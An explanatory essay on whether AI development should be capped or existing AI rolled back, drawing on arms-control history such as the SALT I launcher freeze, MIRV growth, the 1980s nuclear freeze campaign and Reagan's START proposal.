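# Capping AI Development or Rolling Back Existing AI: What the Arms Control Record Shows

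## What it means to cap AI and what it means to roll it back

A cap on artificial intelligence sets a level it may not grow beyond. A rollback reduces what already exists, for instance by withdrawing a model from service, ending one of its uses or giving up some of the chips it runs on. Governments have weighed the same two options in arms control since the 1920s, for warships, missiles and nuclear material. Governments and AI companies now face these options with frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

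Suppose a company runs a frontier model that millions of people use and plans to train a stronger one next year. A government that fears both models can cap development by forbidding the training run, roll back the current model by ordering the company to withdraw it or cut off some of its users, or do both. Cancelling the new model does nothing about harm from the current one, and a company that has withdrawn its current model can still train a successor on the same chips. A milder option is pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI systems without necessarily stopping it.

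A cap can be a freeze, which sets the limit at the current level, or a ceiling, which sets it at a chosen number above or below what the parties now hold. A rollback can be a reduction, which leaves some of the stock in place, or elimination, which takes it to zero. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, which completed the elimination of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared.

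A ceiling below present holdings works first as a rollback and then as a cap. If the limit is 100 missiles and a country has 140, it must get rid of 40 and may not rebuild them. To check the cut, the other side needs a baseline declaration, a statement of what the country held at the start. A freeze technically needs a baseline too, but an observer who can see new construction from outside can often manage without a good one.

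### What a limit on AI can apply to

It is fairly obvious what to count when limiting missiles. A limit on AI could count at least seven different things, and not all of them can be both capped and rolled back.

| Object of the limit | As a cap | As a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model | No run above the largest so far, or above a chosen number | Impossible for finished runs |
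| Measured capability, as scores on agreed tests | No new model may score above the line | Withdraw or weaken models that already do |
| Research into better methods | Stop or limit the experiments | Impossible once others know the methods |
| Chips | No new production or installation | Dismantle or remove installed chips |
| Weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model | No new files, or no further releases | Delete the copies whose holders are known |
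| Access | No new customers or countries | Cut off present users |
| Particular uses, such as choosing targets for weapons | Bar uses that nobody has yet adopted | End uses already under way |

Training and research are activities that a government can stop, but stopping them does not undo what they have already produced. Chips, weights and access are things people hold now, and a government can in principle freeze or reduce any of them.

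The same limit on training compute can be a cap or a rollback, depending on whether it covers existing models. Suppose a proposal limits training compute to a tenth of the largest run so far. If the limit applies only to new training runs, it is a cap, because every existing model can stay in service and only the successors have to be smaller. Adding a ban on running any model trained above the limit would make the proposal a large rollback.

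The candidates also differ in what a regulator would have to observe to enforce them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, lists six rules for pacing a frontier lab and what each requires the regulator to observe. For a pause in which all computing power goes to customers, the regulator must confirm that none is used to train or improve models. A rule that researchers work with a model some months old requires knowing which model they use. A ceiling on danger itself, such as a maximum chance of catastrophe per month, requires observing the hazard, as judged by third-party assessors. This rule is aimed most directly at what people fear, but it is also the one for which no measuring instrument exists.

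### State hazard and step hazard

Whether to cap or roll back AI depends a good deal on where the danger comes from. Step hazard is the danger of creating a new, more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as a system of a given capability exists and is used.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual source for the distinction between state risks and step risks, although the EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* notes some earlier mentions. The standard example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. In early uses of the idea, AI was the step and the world without it was the state. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) roughly estimates that, if natural disasters were the only other threat to human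 survival, delaying superintelligent AI by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percent and raise the natural risk by only 0.0001 percent.

It looks less free once capable AI is already in service, because the AI is then part of the state. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the two hazards together:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × (rate at which F rises)] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the frontier and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is state hazard, which accumulates every month. The term with k(F) is step hazard, which depends on how far capability moves, not how long the move takes. A freeze stops capability from increasing, which eliminates step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate. A rollback reduces state hazard by lowering the capability in use, but does not address the next training run. Pacing by itself spreads the same step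 hazard over a longer time and adds months of state hazard.

State hazard can fall during a freeze, because researchers can spend the time learning how to align, inspect and test the frozen model. This raises S, and every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. If state hazard starts at 1 percent a month and no safety work is done, it adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research adds 1.03 to S, which lowers the monthly hazard to 0.36 percent by the end of the year and the probability of catastrophe over the whole year to roughly 7 percent.

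The objection is right in principle, but the size of the effect is unknown. Gan fitted the research rate to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The findings also have to be applied to models already in use. A company can patch a model that it hosts itself, but it cannot patch copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, on other people's machines. A freeze reduces existing danger to some degree if serious safety work continues during it, but not otherwise.

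Waiting also has drawbacks outside AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who can put off a risky operation until surgeons improve, but who may die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. In his models, which count only the interests of people now alive, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but longer where the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. These results depend heavily on counting only people now alive, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He adds that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

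### Verification, stability and feasibility

The modern theory of arms control dates from around 1960. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), started from the idea that even potential enemies share an interest in exercising some restraint over their own forces. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that this sounded odd at the time because most people saw military policy as the area of sharpest conflict. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) summarises Schelling and Halperin's three aims as reducing the risk of war, its consequences if it came, and the cost of preparing for it.

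Reducing the number of weapons is not on that list, and Schelling's own article *The Future of Arms Control* grants that the level of armament may not fall at all. On this view, a cap can fully succeed without any reductions. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes people who seek stability from those who seek disarmament, and both from governments that negotiate to constrain a rival. Supporters of disarmament want more than a cap but will often accept a modest limit as a first step, whereas supporters of stability want a fixed settlement and distrust partial measures. Two countries can therefore sign the same freeze with different aims.

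To judge any such limit on weapons or AI, it helps to ask whether others can check compliance, whether the result is stable, and who would agree to it.

The verification burden of a limit is the access, equipment, time and exposure of secrets needed to check compliance well enough to rely on it. People tend to forget the exposure of secrets, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) bases its whole explanation on it. Militaries cost the world $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to arm less. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for their failure to do so, cannot be the full answer, because a state can always prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side in to look.

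Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. With no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, after which everyone can see it, and τ is the chance that spies catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is now the gain from having a deal, which the watching state can share to reward compliance, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is what the state could expect from a conflict once armed (W), compared with what it gets if the deal collapses (V), minus the cost of arming (k). If τ is too low, the deal fails, and inspectors are the natural remedy.

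An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. With enough access, the inspecting state may learn so much that it does better by breaking the deal and using that knowledge. If no level of access is enough to reassure one side and little enough to be safe for the other, the two cannot reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. They also find it between the world wars, when Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses, and in the Cold War, when most agreements covered arms that each side could watch on its own. Limits on things that satellites can count are easy to check, whether they are caps or cuts, but limits on what is inside a building are harder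 to check safely.

Stability concerns what happens after everyone has signed an agreement. Jervis describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own security make others less secure, and they respond in kind. An agreement can stop this spiral, but it creates a new fear of breakout, in which a party openly or secretly exceeds the limit to gain an advantage before others can respond. Stability then depends on the response window, the time others have to detect the breakout and act before the party gains that advantage.

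A freeze leaves factories, data centres and skilled staff in place, so a cheat can start quickly. In AI, the time a cheat needs may even shrink while everyone complies, because, as Gan argues, computing power keeps growing during a pause. Removing chips would lengthen that time. However, deep cuts make small violations more important. Ten hidden missiles matter far more when each side is supposed to have none than when each has a thousand. A secretly kept copy of a model that everyone else has deleted would give its holder the same kind of advantage.

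A freeze also preserves whatever is dangerous about the present mix. Jervis's example is the weapon that gives a large advantage to the side that strikes first. In a crisis, such weapons can push even a peaceful government to attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise, and holding their number constant does not help. Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about whether AI has a similar problem. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before AI can match people across most tasks, when rivals misjudge one another. A long freeze would prolong that period, and she thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety. A freeze with inspections would address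 part of Kreps's worry, since rivals would know more about each other, but an unverified freeze would make the problem worse.

Feasibility depends on whether anyone loses something they already have. A cap stops developers from building models that do not exist yet, so nobody has to switch anything off. A rollback withdraws models that already have owners and customers, who notice the loss the same day. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), for the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

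That makes it easier to win support for caps at home. Support abroad depends on which country is ahead. A freeze locks in the leader's advantage, and Amir doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. A common ceiling below present levels is harder for the leader to accept, because it has to give up the most. Domestic politics can change all this. Vaynman's later work links agreements to domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leaders or social unrest, according to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

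### Where the comparison with weapons is weak

Missiles are hard to build, have no civilian use and change slowly. AI models differ on all three counts. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. A model that writes a company's software can also help plan a military operation. The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a year after a freeze on training compute, the limit would be a quarter of what companies would otherwise be using. That would give them a strong reason to evade the limit or look for methods that get more capability from the same compute.

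Arms control scholars worry most about AI's civilian uses, because states want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine this dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant and learn little about the host's conventional forces, but an inspector of AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for their use, which would reveal both economic and military secrets. They conclude that attempts to control AI itself will fail, and propose instead that leading states and companies agree on technical markers that would make military AI systems recognisable. This would in effect abandon limits on capability and keep only limits on particular uses.

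Others object to the comparison because governments own nuclear weapons, while private firms develop most AI and answer to investors and customers, as McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, go further and describe the laboratories as powers in their own right, able to alter global security faster than states can write rules. A treaty between governments would bind these firms only through domestic law.

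Amir accepts arms control as a model for red lines, agreed thresholds and crisis hotlines, but denies that it offers any means of enforcement, because nobody can inspect a model the way one inspects a reactor. His main evidence is that China's chipmaker SMIC produced advanced chips within a year of American export controls meant to prevent it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country targeted by export controls has every reason to work around them. An agreed cap would give both sides something to lose by cheating. The inspection argument is strong against limits on capability, research and weights, but much weaker against limits on chips and large training runs, which need physical equipment. McNamara suggests that governments could track the chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

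## SALT I in 1972: a freeze on missile launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop adding launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles for five years. A launcher is the underground silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. The two governments negotiated the deal, known as the Interim Agreement, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969.

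A freeze suited the United States because only the Soviet Union was adding launchers. The United States had added none since 1967, while the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Soviet Union cared more about antiballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, and wanted an agreement on those alone. The deadlock lasted until 20 May 1971, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*.

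That January, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would accept limits on ABM systems if the Soviet Union did not start building new ICBM launchers while the two sides negotiated over offensive weapons. He and Nixon kept the offer from senior American officials, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*, from the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

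### The terms

Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers, though the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. The Department of State (1972) gave these figures when it sent the agreement to Nixon:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before any trade-in | 656 | 740 |
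| Most submarine launchers allowed after trade-ins | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A trade-in meant dismantling one older launcher for each new submarine launcher above the starting figure, so the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The rule also produced a small rollback. As the Soviet Union gave up its oldest missiles, its ICBM launchers fell from 1,587 in 1975 to 1,398 in 1978, according to Norris, Arkin and Cochran in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. At sea, the limit left the Soviet Union room to add launchers, since they count only 503 Soviet submarine launchers in service at the end of 1972.

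The agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had about 550 and the Soviet Union 140. It also did not limit mobile land-based launchers, missile accuracy or the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides could replace old missiles with better ones, as long as they did not enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent.

### Why the negotiators counted launchers

Each side checked the other by national technical means, its own instruments for watching from outside, such as photographic satellites and the radars that track missile tests. Both promised not to interfere with these instruments or deliberately hide anything from them. The Department of State said the promise would rule out, for example, interfering with a satellite in orbit. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, took up questions about compliance.

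A missile silo takes a long time to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine has to spend months in a shipyard. Satellites can photograph both, but the photographs don't show how many warheads a missile carries. Because the two countries counted launchers, neither had to admit the other's inspectors. This avoided the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn how to attack what they inspect.

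This does not fully explain why the agreement left warheads out. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed a broader freeze he called "Stop Where We Are". It would have banned ABM systems and MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. Neither side would deploy MIRVs without test flights, which the other could watch. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) shows from American archives that an outside advisory committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors.

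Nixon wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs and forbade Smith to present the plan. In 1970 the White House offered a MIRV ban to satisfy Congress, but it included on-site inspections because it expected the Soviets to refuse them. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment, but not testing. Their ban allowed no inspections and would have been very hard to verify. Kieninger grants that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's original plan. Still, the freeze left out MIRVs at least partly because the White House wanted them left out.

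### How the arsenals grew under the freeze

The freeze limited missile launchers, so the United States could add warheads without breaking it. Replacing a Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, with a Minuteman III, which carried three, tripled the warheads in a silo but left the number of launchers unchanged. The Department of State told Nixon that the agreement did not prohibit this conversion or the equivalent one on submarines. By July 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs.

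The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1974. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports from Soviet archives that the three new types carried four, six and eight warheads. They could carry so many because Soviet missiles were larger than American ones. The Soviet ICBM force could lift about four times as much as the American force, but this advantage mattered little until the Soviets learned to divide the load among several warheads.

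The estimates by Norris and colleagues show what happened over the five years:

| | End of 1972 | End of 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Warheads on US missiles | 4,028 | 6,976 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,050 | 2,405 |
| Warheads on Soviet missiles | 2,005 | 3,674 |
| All US strategic warheads, with bombers | 7,601 | 10,580 |
| All Soviet strategic warheads, with bombers | 2,573 | 4,242 |

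The number of American missile warheads rose by 73 percent with no additional launchers. Some of the Soviet growth came from new submarines, which the agreement allowed. The Pentagon's published totals were lower for both countries but also rose. Most of the Soviet increase came later, and by 1980 the 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers carried about 5,000 warheads.

Both the American and Soviet MIRV programmes were under way before SALT I was signed. This counts against Kieninger's argument that the agreement spurred the arms race, at least as an explanation of where the new warheads came from. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American notes from May of that year, already projected that MIRVs would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100, which is roughly what happened. Podvig's data show that the Soviet Union began developing its three MIRVed missiles in 1969 and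 1970. The freeze did nothing to stop either programme. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A limit on training compute would similarly leave developers free to improve their training methods.

MIRVs also made the balance less stable. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, a missile with ten warheads can threaten five enemy missiles, so whoever fires first may destroy far more missiles than it uses. By the late 1970s American analysts feared that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 percent of the US ICBM force. With ten warheads each, those missiles had enough to aim two at nearly every American silo, but the attack would work only if the warheads were accurate enough. US intelligence thought half of them would land within 220 to 280 metres of the target. The Soviet test records that Podvig examined show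 that the distance was 350 to 400 metres. He calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American analysts had estimated it had ten years earlier.

American intelligence had counted the Soviet silos accurately but misjudged the missiles inside them. The resulting alarm helped justify new American weapons, including the MX missile, which carried ten warheads.

### Unequal totals and the demand for equality

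The administration had a reasonable defence of the unequal numbers. The United States had no plans to build more launchers, so without the freeze the Soviet lead of 1,618 to 1,054 would probably have grown. The United States also had more warheads, more bombers and better technology. But Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary for congressional relations, warned before the signing that this argument would persuade only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans, and that everyone else would ask why the Soviets were allowed more missiles.

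Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat and a leading critic of the talks, turned that complaint into a condition on the next treaty by amending the resolution that approved the agreement. Under the amendment, as Schneider summarised it that November in *The Aftermath of SALT*, Congress declared that failure to reach a permanent agreement within five years could put supreme national interests at risk, that a permanent agreement should not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, and that it would support vigorous weapons research. The White House backed Jackson's demand for equality to win over hardline critics, according to a Baltimore Sun editorial in the Congressional Record (1972). The House accepted the amended resolution by 308 votes to 4 (Voteview, House Vote 594, 1972).

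Equality was hard to define. In early 1973 Kissinger offered the National Security Council four definitions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. The sides could be equal in their capacity to strike first, in their capacity to strike back, in launchers and warheads, or in the destruction they could be sure of inflicting. With bombers included, the Soviets had about 2,500 launchers and the Americans about 2,260. A common limit of 2,500 would have given the United States the right to build 240 more. Nixon doubted that the Senate would pay for them and called the right "theoretical".

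In March 1974 Kissinger proposed allowing the Soviets more launchers and the Americans more MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. That November, at Vladivostok, he and President Ford settled on 2,400 launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. These ceilings were high enough that equality required neither side to give up much. The 550 Minuteman IIIs and the 496 tubes on the 31 submarines that the United States converted come to 1,046, well below 1,320, and the Soviet Union had only begun to deploy MIRVs.

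The SALT II treaty, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in June 1979, started from the existing limit of 2,400 and lowered it to 2,250 by the end of 1981, which would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 250 launchers. Within the limit of 1,320, it allowed no more than 1,200 MIRVed missiles, of which at most 820 could be on land. It also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, which the 1972 freeze had not done.

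Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never entered into force. Both countries still largely kept to its main limits for several years. In 1985 the United States retired the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* to stay under the MIRV ceiling (Norris and Cochran 1997, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*). Podvig's figures for 1984 add up to 818 Soviet ICBMs of the MIRVed types, two below the treaty's limit of 820.

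### Did the freeze fail?

John McCloy, who chaired the outside advisory committee, told Nixon in 1970 that leaving MIRVs unrestricted would almost guarantee a new round of competition. He was right, and the freeze failed if its purpose was to stop the growth of nuclear firepower.

One argument for the freeze is that it kept the Soviets from building more missiles. In the same 1973 meeting, the CIA director, James Schlesinger, told Nixon that the agreements had slowed the expansion of Soviet forces. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 ICBMs a year, it would have had 1,000 more by 1977 and could have put several warheads on each. That figure is probably too high, because the build-up was already slowing. Podvig's table of the newer Soviet ICBMs lists 1,254 in 1970 and only 1,293 in 1972. Soviet planners may have slowed down because they expected an agreement or because they had most of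 the silos they wanted, so although the freeze prevented some launchers, nobody can say how many.

The freeze made the number of launchers predictable, but not the number of warheads. Some American projections put Soviet ICBM warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, while Norris and colleagues estimate that there were 6,420 in 1986. The SALT II limits on MIRVed missiles probably explain part of the difference.

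The claim that the freeze made later agreements possible is stronger. SALT II adopted its method of counting launchers and its rule against interfering with satellites, and the treaties that later cut these forces built on both. But the delay made it harder to ban MIRVs. Kissinger warned in early 1973 that the United States had perhaps a year and a half to limit Soviet MIRVs before testing made a ban impossible to verify, and the Soviets started testing that summer.

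Verification worked very well for what the freeze covered. The Soviet ICBM force never reached the 1,618 launchers allowed, and each side could confirm the other's numbers without admitting inspectors. The tradeoff was that the agreement did not cover missile accuracy or warheads, which worried people most by the late 1970s.

The freeze was only partly stable. It lasted beyond its five-year term, which ended in October 1977, because both governments said they would keep observing the limits while they negotiated. Breaking out of the freeze by building new silos would have been slow and visible. But the weapons inside the existing silos gave each side a growing reason to fear a first strike.

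The agreement was easy for both governments to accept because neither had to give up a programme it valued, and Nixon wanted a deal before the 1972 election, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*. Congress approved it overwhelmingly, but only after making clear that it would not accept unequal numbers again.

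## The nuclear freeze campaign and Reagan's call for reductions, 1980 to 1983

SALT I limited missile launchers, and both countries then put more warheads on them. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed a freeze that would cover warheads as well as launchers. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" urged the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Within two years millions of Americans supported the idea. President Reagan replied that the two countries should cut their arsenals first and freeze them afterwards, and Congress spent much of 1982 and 1983 arguing about which should come first.

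### What the freeze would have stopped

Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them in December 1979 that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. She wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral", as she put it in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

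It was simple on a ballot paper but complicated in detail. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Forsberg wanted to ban:

- the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons
- nuclear tests and the assembly of warheads
- the testing, production and deployment of nuclear missiles
- new types of nuclear bombers, and more of the existing types

Under the freeze, both countries could still repair their weapons and replace worn-out ones with the same model. They could also replace each old submarine with a new one, as long as it carried existing missiles. Warheads contain tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so each side would have to keep some reactors running to make more. Fighter-bombers and cruise missiles were harder to include because they can carry either nuclear or ordinary explosives. Forsberg's supporters suggested building only non-nuclear versions, allowing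 one-for-one replacement, or leaving these weapons out and relying on the limits on warheads.

The main premise of the freeze was that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. Forsberg also thought the next generation of weapons would be more dangerous. The American MX, Trident II and Pershing II missiles would be accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. A government that fears losing its missiles may fire them as soon as its radars indicate an attack, even if the alarm is false. Forsberg argued in her 1982 *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, that a freeze would make such a mistake less likely. Her supporters added that without test flights, both sides would slowly lose confidence that a first strike would work.

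### The referendums and the votes in Congress

Voters in western Massachusetts first approved a nuclear freeze in November 1980, on the day Reagan won the presidency. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities Reagan carried there. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. An AP/NBC poll that April found 74 percent of Americans in favour of a verifiable freeze by both countries and 18 percent against. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied for a freeze in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. Freeze measures won on 25 of 28 state and local ballots that November, by the National Academies' count. Wittner counts more local votes and estimates that they covered about a third of the American electorate.

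In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution calling for a freeze followed by reductions. Senator Henry Jackson, who had demanded equal numbers after SALT I, joined John Warner in a rival resolution for a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels", which Reagan endorsed. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) pointed out in *Nuclear Freeze* that the argument was therefore now less about whether to freeze than about when.

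| Date | Vote | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House replaces a freeze-first text with a reductions-first one | 204–202 |
| 5 August 1982 | House passes the amended resolution | 273–125 |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes a heavily amended freeze-first resolution | 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate sets aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | 58–40 |

The House resolutions only expressed an opinion and could not force Reagan to negotiate a freeze. Supporters and opponents both claimed victory on the 1983 resolution, which opponents had amended so that the freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set time.

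### Reagan's opening START proposal

Reagan announced his alternative on 9 May 1982 at Eureka College in Illinois. In the speech, *Address by President Reagan* (1982), he renamed the negotiations the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and proposed cutting missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels. According to Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), the first phase would allow each side 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 missiles. No more than half the warheads could be on land. A second phase would limit throw-weight, the weight a missile force can carry, to less than the American level.

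The Congressional Research Service (1982) worked out what each country would have to give up, using the existing American throw-weight as the limit:

| | Limit | US cut | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads | 5,000 | 2,452 | 2,400 |
| Missiles | 850 | 746 | more than 1,400 |
| Throw-weight, in pounds | 4 million | almost none | about 7 million |

The two countries would have cut almost the same number of warheads, but the limit of 2,500 on land-based warheads meant the cuts would have fallen on very different parts of their forces. The United States had only 2,152 warheads on land, so it could have taken its whole cut from the 5,300 on its submarines. The Soviet Union had fewer than 2,500 on submarines and would have had to take its cut from its land-based missiles, which were the core of its force. The first phase left out bombers, where the United States was ahead.

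START could also have weakened stability by making each remaining missile a more tempting target. The American force averaged 4.7 warheads per missile, but a country that kept its full allowance of 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles would have averaged 5.9. A later presidential directive, held in the Reagan Library, raised the proposed limit to as many as 1,250 missiles, which would have lowered the average to four.

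### Would a freeze have locked in a Soviet advantage?

On 31 March 1982 Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because the Soviet Union, he said, had a "definite margin of superiority". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) supported him with these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 |
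| Bombers, including medium-range ones | 376 | 835 |
| Strategic warheads | about 9,000 | about 7,500 |

Freeze supporters replied that the United States had more warheads, more long-range bombers and submarines that were harder to find. They thought each country's ability to destroy the other many times over mattered more than any such comparison. The Heritage Foundation replied that the United States had to plan around the weapons that would survive a surprise attack, which might destroy most of its ICBMs and bombers and almost half its missile submarines.

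Reagan also said in a 1982 address that the United States had frozen its number of land-based missiles in 1965 while the Soviet Union kept building. He was right about the missiles, but the United States had not frozen the number of warheads on them.

Some critics accepted that the two sides' forces were equal but thought they would not stay equal under a freeze. American weapons were older and would wear out sooner. Forsberg's freeze did not cover air defences or submarine-hunting equipment, so the Soviets could keep improving theirs while American bombers and submarine missiles stayed the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) answered that the first freeze would probably last about five years, too short for these changes to matter much. The House added air defences to its 1983 resolution, which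 met part of the objection but would have made the freeze harder to negotiate and check.

The claim of Soviet superiority was weaker than it seemed at the time, because it relied heavily on the fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos, which Podvig's research has since shown to be exaggerated. But a freeze is acceptable to both governments only if neither believes it is behind, and they had no agreed way to measure this. In 1964, when the United States was well ahead, it proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1982 the Soviet Union supported a freeze and the United States opposed one.

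### Would a freeze have made reductions harder?

Reagan told a meeting of evangelical Christians in March 1983 that a freeze "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously". He argued that the Soviet Union might give up some of its own missiles to stop the new American ones, but that if a freeze had already stopped them, the United States would have much less to offer. The Heritage Foundation gave two examples, saying that the Soviets had signed the ABM Treaty to head off a more advanced American system and had agreed to discuss their missiles in Europe only after NATO decided to deploy its own.

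The Federation of American Scientists replied that each side would freeze its arsenal in return for the other doing the same, and that they would then exchange cuts on the same basis. It suggested that both countries reduce their forces by the same percentage each year, perhaps 5 or 7 percent, and choose for themselves which weapons to scrap. At 7 percent, an arsenal would halve in about ten years.

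Who was right depends on the kind of cuts one wanted. Under a freeze, both countries would still have had reasons to make equal percentage cuts, because these would save money and leave fewer missiles aimed at them. But Reagan wanted the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States, and the Soviets had little reason to do so unless they got something else in return. His arms control director, Eugene Rostow, called the aim "unequal reductions to equal levels". The Federation conceded that anyone who wanted one-sided Soviet cuts should oppose a freeze.

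Freeze supporters objected that both countries could keep building weapons while they negotiated reductions. Reagan's programme to modernise American strategic forces would cost about $180 billion between 1982 and 1987, and the Jackson-Warner resolution would have let it continue during the talks. The Soviet Union could have kept building too, which would have left more weapons to negotiate away. Reagan had been in office for nearly 16 months before he made his proposal, and critics joked that START should have been called STALL, according to Time.

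However, a comprehensive freeze would also have needed long negotiations. Many SALT supporters expected years of argument over what counted as a repair or a nuclear-capable aircraft, while both countries kept building weapons. They preferred to ratify SALT II, which was already signed. Forsberg's supporters thought a total ban would be quicker to write because it needed fewer definitions. This is doubtful, given how many exceptions she had to allow.

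The campaign adopted a better plan in December 1983. It would press Congress to stop funding nuclear tests and the testing and deployment of new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union stopped these activities too. The two countries could then negotiate about production with the most visible activities already on hold.

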